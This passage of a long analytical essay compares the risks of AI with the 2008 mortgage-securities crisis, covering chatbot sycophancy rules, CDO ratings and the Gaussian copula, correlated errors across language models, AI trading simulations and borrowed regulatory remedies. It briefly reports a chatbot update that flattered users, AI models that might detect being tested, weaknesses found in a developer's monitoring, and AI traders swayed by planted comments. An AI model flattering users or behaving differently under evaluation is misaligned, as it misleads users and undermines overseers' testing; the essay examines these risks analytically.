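One objection is that rules about a chatbot's design are partly rules about speech. A law against agreeing too readily with users would require someone to decide when agreement is unwarranted, including in arguments about politics or religion. Liability could also make companies too cautious. Fang and colleagues mention research suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide, but a company afraid of being sued might make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject.

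The other objection is that the evidence is weak. A trial with about 2,000 adults found no difference in health between those who used warm, friendly chatbots and those who used cold ones, so a rule against warm chatbots would be hard to defend on health grounds. The case for protecting children is stronger because they may be more vulnerable, but none of the large trials focused on them.

Neither objection is a strong argument against requiring companies to test for sycophancy before release, publish the results and give independent researchers access to data. Companies could still decide what their chatbots say, the requirement would cost little, and governments could drop it if it proved useless. OpenAI promised after the April update to add sycophancy tests to its release process, so a law would mainly stop companies from skipping them when a competitor is ahead. "Understand it first"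 is a practical demand here, because some of OpenAI's testers had noticed the problem but nobody had measured it.

Liability is more useful than testing for harms that take years to appear or affect very few people, because testing won't reveal them. It can work without new laws, as the attorneys general are trying to show with existing consumer protection law. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose what they know, which is how the public learned about Project Mercury. But lawsuits start only after someone has been hurt, and a jury that hears about one terrible case learns little about how often such cases happen or how many people the same chatbot has helped.

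## What was not understood about mortgage securities before 2008?

While social media harmed its users one at a time, the mortgage securities of the 2000s harmed people who had never heard of them. Losses on the securities nearly brought down the world's banks, and millions of people lost their jobs in the recession that followed. Unlike a language model, or even a ranked feed, these securities worked by rules that people had written down in full. Each contract set out who would receive each dollar, and in what order. It is harder to say what the people who made and bought the securities failed to understand, and whether they wanted to understand it.

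### How a home loan became an AAA security

A lender that keeps a home loan loses money if the borrower stops paying. From the 1970s, American lenders increasingly sold their loans through a process called securitisation. An investment bank collected thousands of loans and sold them to a company that existed only to own them. The company paid for the loans by selling securities to investors, then passed the homeowners' monthly payments on to those investors. The securities were ranked in tranches. The lowest tranche paid the most interest but took the first losses. The senior tranche, by far the largest, lost money only after losses had wiped out every tranche below it.

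The first mortgage securities carried a government guarantee, which had a lasting effect on how investors thought about risk, according to *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), a study based on 87 interviews. Investors didn't need to worry about default, so they worried that borrowers would repay early and investors would have to reinvest at a lower rate. Many kept this focus after banks began issuing mortgage securities without a guarantee. According to a 2007 textbook, investors in senior tranches typically assumed they would be repaid and wondered only when.

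By then many of the loans were much riskier. Subprime loans, which go mostly to people with poor credit records, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when they made up more than a fifth of all new American mortgages (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, *The Economics of Structured Finance*, 2009).

Most investors relied on three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, which grade debts from AAA downwards. S&P required an AAA tranche to be able to withstand defaults as severe as those of the Great Depression, which for a pool of risky loans might mean 40% of borrowers defaulting. The agencies gave AAA ratings to about four-fifths of a typical subprime deal.

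The tranches rated BBB, near the bottom of what many funds could buy, were harder to sell. Their buyers often checked the loans themselves, and some refused to buy until the bank changed the pool. Bankers got around these buyers by pooling BBB tranches from many deals in a CDO and dividing the CDO into its own ranked tranches. The agencies rated most of the result AAA. "So we created the investor," one banker told a conference, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up. By 2005–06 CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches, and the careful buyers had almost disappeared.

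### Two bonds

Coval and colleagues use two bonds to explain how pooling could turn risky debts into apparently safe ones. Each bond has a 10% chance of default. A senior claim on the pair fails only if both bonds default, and a junior claim fails if either does. If the defaults are independent, like two coin tosses, the chances of failure are:

senior claim: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

junior claim: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19%

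The bank now has one very safe claim and one very risky one. It can repeat the process by pooling the junior claims from two separate pairs of bonds and issuing a new senior claim that fails only if both junior claims fail:

new senior claim: 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6%

This claim looks safer than any of the four bonds behind it. CDOs made from BBB tranches relied on the same reasoning, applied to many thousands of loans. But this apparent safety depends on estimates of how often the bonds default and how strongly their defaults are correlated.

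| Chance that the claim fails | Bonds default 10% of the time, independently | Bonds default 20% of the time, independently | Bonds default 10% of the time, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior claim on two bonds | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Junior claim on two bonds | 19% | 36% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two junior claims | 3.6% | 13% | 10% |

If the bonds default twice as often as the bank expected, the new senior claim fails 13% of the time. If the bonds all default together, every claim is as risky as a single bond despite the pooling.

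Coval and colleagues also simulated 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each, and a second-round CDO made from their middle tranches. When each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, even the middle tranche of the second-round CDO deserved an AAA rating. When they raised the chance to 10%, that tranche lost half its expected payoff, while the senior tranches of the original CDOs lost only about 0.01%. The second round of pooling therefore made the results much more sensitive to mistakes about the bonds. Mortgage securities were already divided into tranches, so CDOs made from them were second-round products.

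### The Gaussian copula

Real defaults are partly correlated, so banks needed a way to calculate how likely borrowers were to default together. The best-known method is the Gaussian copula, a function that uses the bell curve to combine separate probabilities into a joint one. Others had already built similar models, but David Li's *On Default Correlation* (1999, revised 2000) introduced the copula to the problem. Li took the idea from actuarial science and modelled how long each borrower would go before defaulting.

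A simple version gives each bond a random score from a bell curve and treats the bond as defaulting if the score is in the lowest 10%. A number called the correlation sets how closely the scores move together. A computer repeats the draw many thousands of times and counts how often each tranche loses money. For the two bonds above, the senior claim fails 1% of the time at a correlation of 0, about 2.2% at 0.3, about 5.6% at 0.8 and 10% at 1.

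This method leaves out causes of default such as falling house prices and unemployment, so a correlation estimated in good years may be far too low for bad ones. Unless the correlation is perfect, the formula also treats the most extreme events as almost independent, although they often happen together in a severe slump. Because the correlation is a fixed input, the formula can't show how CDOs themselves might change lending and make borrowers more likely to default together.

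S&P adopted a Gaussian copula model in 2001. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, S&P had too little data to estimate the correlation between mortgage securities reliably, so it used 0.3, the value it used for companies in the same industry. Moody's used a similar figure. Another interviewee said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB tranches unprofitable.

The agencies also counted the benefit of diversification twice. One group of analysts rated the mortgage securities and gave higher ratings to pools that mixed loans from all over the country. A second group, which rated the CDOs, accepted those ratings and gave higher ratings to CDOs that mixed securities. But mixing the securities added little protection, because all the pools were still exposed to a nationwide fall in house prices.

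Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one rating agency did a rough calculation starting from the mortgages themselves and found a correlation of about 0.8. They weren't responsible for rating these CDOs at the time and never wrote up the result, another case of institutional ignorance.

In 2009 Wired magazine called the Gaussian copula the formula that killed Wall Street. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, think this charge needs qualifying. Rating agencies also used Gaussian copula models to rate CDOs made from company debts, and those CDOs did far less damage. Even for mortgages, the same formula would have given a much more pessimistic result with a correlation of 0.8. The formula made it easy to specify a precise correlation, but nobody had good grounds for choosing one.

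### What the ratings predicted

MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P's CDO model assumed in 2006 with what happened to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

| Original rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share that had defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

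Most AAA tranches of the mortgage securities had avoided default by then, though the agencies had downgraded many of them. The BBB tranches did so badly that the AAA tranches of CDOs made from them failed too. Coval and colleagues report that, of 30 AAA tranches of CDOs that Merrill Lynch arranged in 2007, the agencies downgraded 27 to "junk" (below investment grade). For comparison, in Fitch's historical data, an AAA company bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years.

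More than 80% of CDOs issued in 2007 had an "event of default" under their contracts, compared with around 30% of those issued in 2005. This usually meant that the pool was no longer worth enough to cover the tranches originally rated AAA. The later CDOs did worse partly because lenders had become less careful and because the newest borrowers had bought homes just before prices fell.

### How the losses spread

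In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses of $290 billion on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) made from mortgage securities and similar debts. Losses of that size didn't have to cause a worldwide crisis. The fall in technology shares from 2000 to 2002 had wiped out about $5 trillion, and the recession that accompanied it was mild. The CDO losses did more damage because banks and insurers bore most of them and had borrowed heavily.

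The safest-looking tranches paid too little interest to attract many outside investors, so banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept large amounts of them. International rules encouraged this by letting banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones.

Borrowing to invest, known as leverage, makes even a small loss dangerous. Suppose a bank owns $100 of assets, bought with $4 of its own capital and $96 of borrowed money. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has $3 of capital left. To restore its original ratio of capital to assets, it must sell $24 of its remaining $99 of assets, leaving $75. If many banks sell at once, they drive down prices and cause one another further losses.

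Much of the borrowing was also short-term. Banks set up investment companies that used short-term loans to buy long-term securities, which worked only as long as lenders kept renewing the loans. In June 2007 Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two troubled hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns, but could sell them for only about 20% of their face value. This gave lenders reason to doubt the value of similar securities. *End of the World Trade* explains that banks lend to one another when they believe one another's accounts, and that the British bank Northern Rock failed when such lending stopped.

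The insurer AIG connected many of these banks because it had sold them credit default swaps, which, much like insurance, pay out if a security defaults. An insurer might charge about $1.5 million a year to cover $1 billion of the safest CDO tranches. The contracts could require AIG to hand over cash as the tranches lost value or when its own credit rating fell. AIG could not meet these demands. In September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US central bank agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. If AIG had collapsed, banks would have borne losses they thought they had insured against. AIG eventually wrote off $33.2 billion on these contracts, about half its total losses.

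Swaps also increased the total at stake, because a swap's buyer didn't have to own the security it covered. Hedge funds that expected mortgages to fail bought swaps on BBB tranches, and banks built "synthetic" CDOs to sell those swaps. A single defaulting tranche could therefore cause losses for many investors who had never financed a home loan. These bets let banks create more CDOs than the supply of real loans allowed.

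*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) tallies about $520 billion in write-downs by banks and insurers. CDOs did not cause all of these losses. MacKenzie attributes the troubles of Lehman and the British bank HBOS mainly to an older kind of reckless lending, particularly on commercial property.

### People who saw the danger

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that finance might have become more dangerous. Investment managers' bonuses rewarded steady gains and keeping up with rivals. This encouraged managers to take the same risks as everyone else, and to favor risks that made money in most years but occasionally caused a disaster. Rajan added that banks still carried some of the risk on the loans they sold. If banks suffered losses and nobody knew which ones had them, they might stop lending to one another, which could lead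 to a full-blown crisis.

Rajan's description closely matched the later panic, though he didn't predict the housing collapse or single out mortgage CDOs. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the conference that the premise of Rajan's paper was largely misguided. In April 2006 the IMF, where Rajan still worked, reported a growing recognition that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient.

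Before the crisis, some investment bank analysts had estimated what falling house prices would do to mortgage securities. The economists Kristopher Gerardi, Andreas Lehnert, Shane Sherlund and Paul Willen reviewed the banks' research in 2008. In one report from 2005, analysts estimated that subprime loans would lose 5.6% of their value in the most likely case, and 17.1% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They called the second scenario a "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance. Gerardi and colleagues concluded that analysts broadly understood how sensitive the loans were to house prices but thought a large fall very unlikely. American house prices eventually fell by more than a quarter, about twice as far as in the meltdown scenario.

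The analysts' own odds should have alarmed anyone who owned an AAA CDO, even though this finding seems to make the failure one of forecasting. In a typical subprime deal, the tranches below AAA made up about 19% of the total, and the BBB tranches were near the bottom. A loss of 17% would probably have wiped out the BBB tranches, and with them most of the value of a CDO made from them. The analysts' 5% chance of such a loss was about 26 times the ten-year default rate of an AAA company bond. So even people who thought a housing slump improbable could have seen that the CDO ratings were wrong by combining the loan forecast with the structure of the CDO.

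Few people combined knowledge of mortgage securities with knowledge of CDOs. MacKenzie finds that specialists in mortgage securities knew about growing fraud and careless lending, while specialists in CDOs knew how much depended on the assumed correlation, but the two groups often worked in separate departments. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, came close to combining the two in 2003, when he argued that the usual methods understated correlation and ignored its tendency to rise in a downturn. But he did not single out the correlation between mortgage securities of the same type, which turned out to matter most.

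In 29 interviews with banks' modellers, MacKenzie and Spears found that many were highly critical of the Gaussian copula, and some barely considered it a proper model. Eight of the interviews took place before the crisis, when nobody yet had a reason to shift the blame. Nearly all the modellers continued to use the copula, because traders needed a common way to discuss prices, and banks relied on it to control risk and to calculate the profits on which they based bonuses. The familiar story that bankers mistook a formula for reality is therefore unfair to many of the modellers, although they may still have underestimated how wrong the model was.

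### Did they want to know?

Perhaps the people who did not know the risks had reasons not to find out. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that was too strict could lose business. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products such as CDOs. In an email that US regulators later published, one rating analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the analyst's agency hoped that everyone would be rich and retired before the CDO market collapsed.

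In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that a rating agency's model was more accurate than the agency's actual ratings. On average, the AAA tranches were larger than the model justified. This is good evidence that something other than the mathematics affected the ratings, and an obvious possible reason is that the agency wanted to keep customers. But following the model strictly would not have prevented the disaster, because it assumed too low a correlation between defaults.

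The people who built CDOs earned fees based on how much they sold. The former head of CDOs at Merrill Lynch told the FCIC that he did not track how the deals performed afterwards. According to the FCIC, CDO managers had once reassured investors by buying the riskiest tranches of their own deals, but they put in less of their own money as the boom went on. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", while acknowledging that the supply of easy credit would end.

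Incentives also shaped what the agencies put in their models. In a conference call in March 2007, a fund manager's colleague asked Fitch what would happen if house prices fell by 1–2% a year for an extended period. According to the fund manager, whom Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch replied that its models would break down completely, and that a 2% decline might damage even tranches rated AA or AAA. Fitch could answer as soon as it was asked, but it had less reason to raise the question itself, since a model that assumed weaker house prices would have meant fewer AAA ratings to sell.

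Many banks kept dangerous tranches for themselves at least partly because they misjudged the risk, not just out of greed. The clearest example is a trading group at Morgan Stanley that expected subprime loans to fail. In late 2006 it held contracts that would pay out if $2 billion of BBB mortgage tranches defaulted. To cover the cost of these contracts, it insured about $16 billion of AAA CDO tranches for other investors. These CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranches it was betting against, so if the group was right about the loans, the CDOs would probably fail too. The traders missed this danger even though they distrusted the mortgages and would have profited from seeing it. When the CDOs failed, Morgan Stanley lost $9 billion.

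The Swiss bank UBS made a similar mistake. MacKenzie estimates that it earned about $7.5 million a year, a tiny sum for a bank of its size, from holding $15 billion of CDO tranches and buying insurance on them. The bank's accounting rules let traders record the expected profit immediately, which gave them a personal reason to like the trade. But their managers probably would not have accepted so little if they had thought the tranches might fail.

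MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies recognised the danger of mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the sake of fees. He thinks they mostly extended familiar routines to a new product. This may be too generous, given the emails and Griffin and Tang's results, but the ratings were also too inaccurate to be explained entirely by deliberate favours to customers. A study that MacKenzie cites suggests that between 2005 and 2007 the agencies reduced the share of a typical subprime deal rated below AAA from about 24% to 19%, whereas the actual default rates in his table are between 12 and more than 300 times the assumed ones. Incentives probably explain why so few people investigated, but the banks were willing to hold the securities because they did not know how risky they were.

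### Knowledge of the parts

Bankers understood how each mortgage security worked because they had designed it. Analysts could estimate how falling house prices would directly affect a pool of loans, and some had done so fairly well. The effects on the financial system as a whole were the least understood.

Part of what was not understood was how CDOs had changed mortgage lending. Rating agencies relied on default rates from before that change. CDOs would buy almost any BBB tranche, so lenders could sell poor loans as easily as good ones, and the extra credit helped to push up house prices. While prices were high, struggling borrowers could sell or refinance, which kept defaults low and made the ratings look right. When prices fell, these borrowers all lost those options at the same time. By the end of 2009, about 16% of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure and another 25% were behind on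 payments.

The other part was how far the banks shared the same risks. Each bank knew its own insurance contracts and short-term debts, but not how many others held the same securities, depended on the same lenders or had bought protection from AIG. The IMF did not know this either when it praised the spreading of risk in 2006. Rajan had understood the general danger without these details, and regulators could have demanded them. But nobody had put together the information on holdings, debts and insurance contracts that would have shown how losses on American home loans could threaten banks across the world.

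## Is AI like the financial system before 2008?

People who compare AI with finance before 2008 make three different claims. One is that AI models are opaque products whose risks people misjudge, as they misjudged CDOs. Another is that AI could cause a financial crisis if banks and funds let it trade, lend and manage risk. The last is that companies have borrowed so much to build AI that their lenders could fail if it disappoints.

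Only the first two are about a technology that people don't understand. Debt could cause a crisis even if engineers fully understood AI models, or if companies had borrowed to build railways or office blocks instead. Warnings about AI companies' debts may therefore be correct, but they don't support step 3 of the argument from analogy.

### Rating agencies and AI evaluators

Investors who couldn't analyse a CDO relied on a rating from an agency that the seller had chosen and paid. Test results play a similar role for businesses that can't analyse an AI model, and most of them come from the developer or from outsiders the developer has given access to the model. Developers can also redact what those outsiders publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study.

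But AI evaluators depend on developers in a different way. A strict rating agency could lose paying customers. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it needs their permission to study unreleased models. The risk of losing access is a reason to be tactful, but probably a weaker one than the risk of losing income. In October, METR and Redwood Research still published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring.

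Regulations also let banks hold less capital against AAA-rated securities, which made inflated ratings worth paying for. AI test results mostly lack this kind of legal value. If governments start to reward developers for passing an evaluation, the same pressure to inflate results could appear in AI.

Making evaluators independent would not be enough, because an honest evaluator with a poor test can still be wrong, as the credit rating agencies' models were.

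### Do different models make the same mistakes?

CDOs failed because so many loans defaulted together. The equivalent danger for AI is that one flaw affects thousands of organisations at once because they rely on the same few models. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the growing of a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out the theory in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule may look best to each organisation that uses it, yet leave society worse off than if each had made its own, less accurate judgements.

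Using several companies' models would help only if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking randomly among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

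Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank CVs, about 20% got no interview. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, firms made the best hires when they all used the latest models, because greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

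A later paper, which shares an author with that one, questions how much of the agreement is really surprising. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Suppose that, whenever a model gets a certain question wrong, it has a 75% chance of choosing one tempting answer and a 12.5% chance of choosing each of the other two. Two models that choose independently will then coincide this often:

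0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 59%

That is almost exactly the agreement Kim and colleagues found, and it requires no shared flaw. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the real data, most of the excess agreement on the first set of questions disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On the second set, some excess agreement remained, and it seemed to be related to whether the models shared a developer or origin.

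The adjustment can also hide weaknesses that models share. If every model in a sample fails on a question, the method treats the question as hard, even if that isn't why they failed. When Jo and colleagues applied the adjustment to OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared to make independent mistakes. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added more varied models.

The risk of many AI systems failing at once depends more on whether they make the same errors than on why they do. In 2007, homeowners defaulted together largely because house prices fell. An analyst who adjusted for house prices might have found the defaults nearly independent, but the CDOs backed by those mortgages would still have failed. The reason does matter when choosing a remedy, because a second AI supplier is little help with questions that are hard for every model, while a person might help.

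Most evidence from other tasks also suggests that different AI models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that similarity varied widely among ten models on 62 tasks. One group deviated in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between a Claude model and a Gemini model was only 0.12.

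Counting suppliers is therefore a poor measure of safety, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns. Someone has to test whether the particular models fail together on the particular task. Even then, an average may not be enough, because joint failures can be more common in extreme conditions, as they were with mortgages. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by AI tend to fail on the same inputs, and more so on extreme ones, such as the largest input a program must handle.

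### Tests from good years

Rating agencies based their estimates of mortgage defaults on years when house prices were rising. AI developers likewise test models in conditions that may differ from those in which they will be used. Using a financial product or an AI model can also change the conditions it operates in, as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) changed mortgage lending. Similarly, AI agents that perform safely alone may end up interacting with thousands of others.

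AI testers have a clear advantage because they can run a model repeatedly in artificial emergencies, while nobody could rerun the American housing market. But bad scenarios are useful only if someone works out their consequences, and few people worked out what the housing "meltdown" in bank analysts' scenarios would do to CDOs. An AI company could make a similar mistake if one team measures how often a model breaks its rules, another decides how many copies to run, and nobody combines the two figures.

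### AI that trades and lends

In 2020, Gary Gensler, then a professor at MIT, and his research assistant Lily Bailey wrote about AI as a possible cause of financial crises. Their paper, *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, is about the method of training large neural networks that also produces language models. They worry that firms will use the same data, similar model designs and the same few suppliers, while regulators apply rules from an earlier era. Models trained on the same data would then make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep" (quoted by MIT Sloan), and investors would crowd into the same trades.

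Gensler later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where he repeated the warning, as Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) describes. He compared the danger to the herding into subprime mortgages before 2008, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler*. That example also shows that people can herd without AI. The paper's claim is a hypothesis about a later stage of adoption, and supporting it would require evidence that AI makes herding worse.

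Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect AI to change how fast the old causes of crises take effect, not to create new basic ones. Banks would still borrow too much, rush for safe assets when frightened, and distrust one another because they can't see one another's risks.

In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, a bank or fund hit by bad news can either run, by selling assets, calling in loans and no longer lending to others, or stay, by holding on or even buying while prices are low. Staying is right if the trouble will pass, but if a crisis is coming, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Each seller also gives the others more reason to sell. AI programs that choose to stay could prevent a panic, but if they choose to run, a collapse that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. The two researchers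 therefore expect AI to make markets calmer on most days but crises more severe.

They also doubt that AI can learn to make this choice well. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details, so the programs have the least data on the situations where their decisions matter most. Programs can also react to one another in ways their owners would not want. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic, but an AI program might sell everything before its owner could answer a call from the central bank.

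Much of this is reasoning about programs that pursue profit efficiently. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledged in 2024 that AI had not yet caused a notable crisis. Part of their evidence comes from older trading algorithms, which they blame for the stock market crash of 19 October 1987.

A more recent experiment put language models into a simulated market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They separated the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value from everything else. If this remainder differs randomly between traders, it cancels out in a large market. If it is correlated, some of it survives however many traders there are:

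variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ is the average correlation. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. For these models, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so adding traders could remove only about half of it. The correlation was higher among more capable models.

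Ross and colleagues then ran markets in which AI traders replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. In another run, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

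This is good evidence that similar AI traders can help a market in one situation and harm it in another, but it isn't a simulation of 2008. The comments told the traders to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. The market also had no lenders who could demand their money back, and such demands did much of the damage in 2008.

Financial authorities have been more concerned about cyberattacks and dependence on suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates regulators and central banks from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) explains that the FSB's October 2025 report looked at how authorities could monitor AI use, particularly reliance on a small number of suppliers. They were still working out how to collect the kind of information that nobody had put together before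 2008. The Bank of England had warned in April 2025 that AI trading programs might take similar positions, or even learn that they could profit from a crisis.

By August 2026 the FSB's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, was calling cyber risk the most immediate concern. In a letter published by the FSB (2026), he urged governments to support the safe release of advanced models. Seers reported for Reuters that he said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of these models. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Jon Danielsson (2026) argues that most cyberattacks stay contained, and that one is likely to become a financial crisis only if it comes when the financial system is already under stress.

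The second claim is a more convincing comparison with 2008 than the first, because the crisis would still spread through debts and runs, as in 2008. But an AI-driven crisis of this kind remains a prediction.

### The debt behind the boom

Elizabeth Warren made the third claim in a speech on 22 April 2026, calling the parallels with 2008 "striking" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event*, 2026). She said AI companies were borrowing huge sums for data centres and chips, partly from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system but borrow from banks. She argued that complicated deals hid who would bear the losses, and that lenders might all try to get out at once if revenue fell short of expectations.

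Warren said the industry would need about $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to justify its spending, and had earned $20 billion in 2025. But AI revenue has grown very quickly since then, and some of the biggest spenders can pay for much of their building from other profits. A fall in AI shares would not necessarily cause a crisis. The technology crash of 2000–02 did not cause one, because banks had not borrowed heavily to own the shares.

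The risk therefore depends on who has lent and how much those lenders have borrowed. Bailey's letter gives Warren some support, since it warns that rising leverage, high valuations and optimism about AI could make a market fall worse. But here it is the debt that people don't understand, and interpretability research would do nothing about that.

### What stopped the losses in 2008

The losses on CDOs spread through debts, insurance contracts and runs. An AI model's mistakes have no directly comparable way to spread. If a chatbot gives one company bad legal advice, no other company has to sell anything as a result. Two companies using the same model may both get the bad advice, but one company's loss doesn't cause the other's, as it can in a run. AI could spread harm in other ways, such as through agents that pass instructions to one another or a break-in at a supplier that thousands of firms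 use, but nobody has shown that these would be as powerful as a bank run.

Finance also had authorities who could step in. The US central bank could rescue AIG because AIG lacked money, which central banks can create. No institution can supply reliable AI behaviour at short notice. But a developer can sometimes withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with an update that made its model flatter users, while the owner of a bad CDO could only sell it to someone else. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that switching off AI may be much harder once a market depends on it.

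Finally, the dangers of AI get far more public attention than those of CDOs did. Rajan's warning met with scepticism, whereas the heads of AI companies now issue warnings themselves. This attention makes complete surprise less likely, but regulators can't learn from it which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same model. That is the kind of practical knowledge that was missing in 2008.

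### Remedies borrowed from finance

Independent auditing is the most direct remedy for the problem raised by the comparison with rating agencies. Legislators have considered it in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405). As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. The original version of SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

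That protection is the part most likely to repeat the rating agencies' history. A certificate that protects its holder from lawsuits is valuable even if the inspection behind it was poor, so developers would have a reason to look for a lenient certifier. It is also a problem if developers pay the certifiers who review them, but it may be manageable. Companies pay the accountants who audit their finances, but Congress created a body to inspect those accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed, and investors can sometimes sue them. An AI audit law needs to put similar pressure on auditors, and should preferably let someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

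Stress tests are more useful against shared failures. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups against the same hypothetical recession, published the results and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in all. The test helped to restore confidence partly because the government was ready to supply the money if investors would not. Before 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, had also tested them regularly, but they passed until shortly before the government had to take them over. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated its model and had assumed too small a fall in house prices.

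A regulator could give many companies' AI systems the same simulated emergency and check whether they all make the same mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a similar test for finance, in which a regulator's AI would ask banks' AI how it would respond to a shock. Banks might try to game the questions, and a model might detect that it was being tested. Even so, this is the most promising of the borrowed remedies, because it looks for system-wide effects that no company can find by testing its own model. Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that central banks commit in advance to lend or buy when prices fall by a set amount, since officials may not have time to deliberate.

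Rules on model risk cover the organisations that use AI. In 2011 American bank regulators told banks to have people independent of a model's builders check its design, compare its predictions with outcomes, and track its limits. A bank can compare a language model's predictions with outcomes, but it can do little to check the design, because nobody can fully explain the design that training produces. The rules are still valuable because they make a bank find out where it relies on a model. *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* reports that the FSB has finalised 12 sound practices for financial institutions' use of AI. Orrick (2026) notes that the draft of these practices was neither an international standard nor written for the risks of the most advanced models.

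AI companies have so far preferred voluntary commitments. Several made them to the White House in July 2023, as recorded in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed another such accord, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable.

American regulators tried something similar in finance. From 2004, the five largest American investment banks could choose to have the SEC supervise their whole business. By late September 2008, Lehman had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to other banks, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chair, Christopher Cox, said it was now clear that "voluntary regulation does not work" and ended the programme.

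His verdict was a little too simple, because the SEC's inspector general found that the agency's staff knew about Bear Stearns's heavy borrowing and concentration in mortgage securities but did not make the bank reduce them. Outside auditors could face the same problem under the White House accord. They may well find dangers that a developer has missed or played down, but the developer can still decide to release the model.

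## Are the three cases a fair sample, and could understanding have come first?

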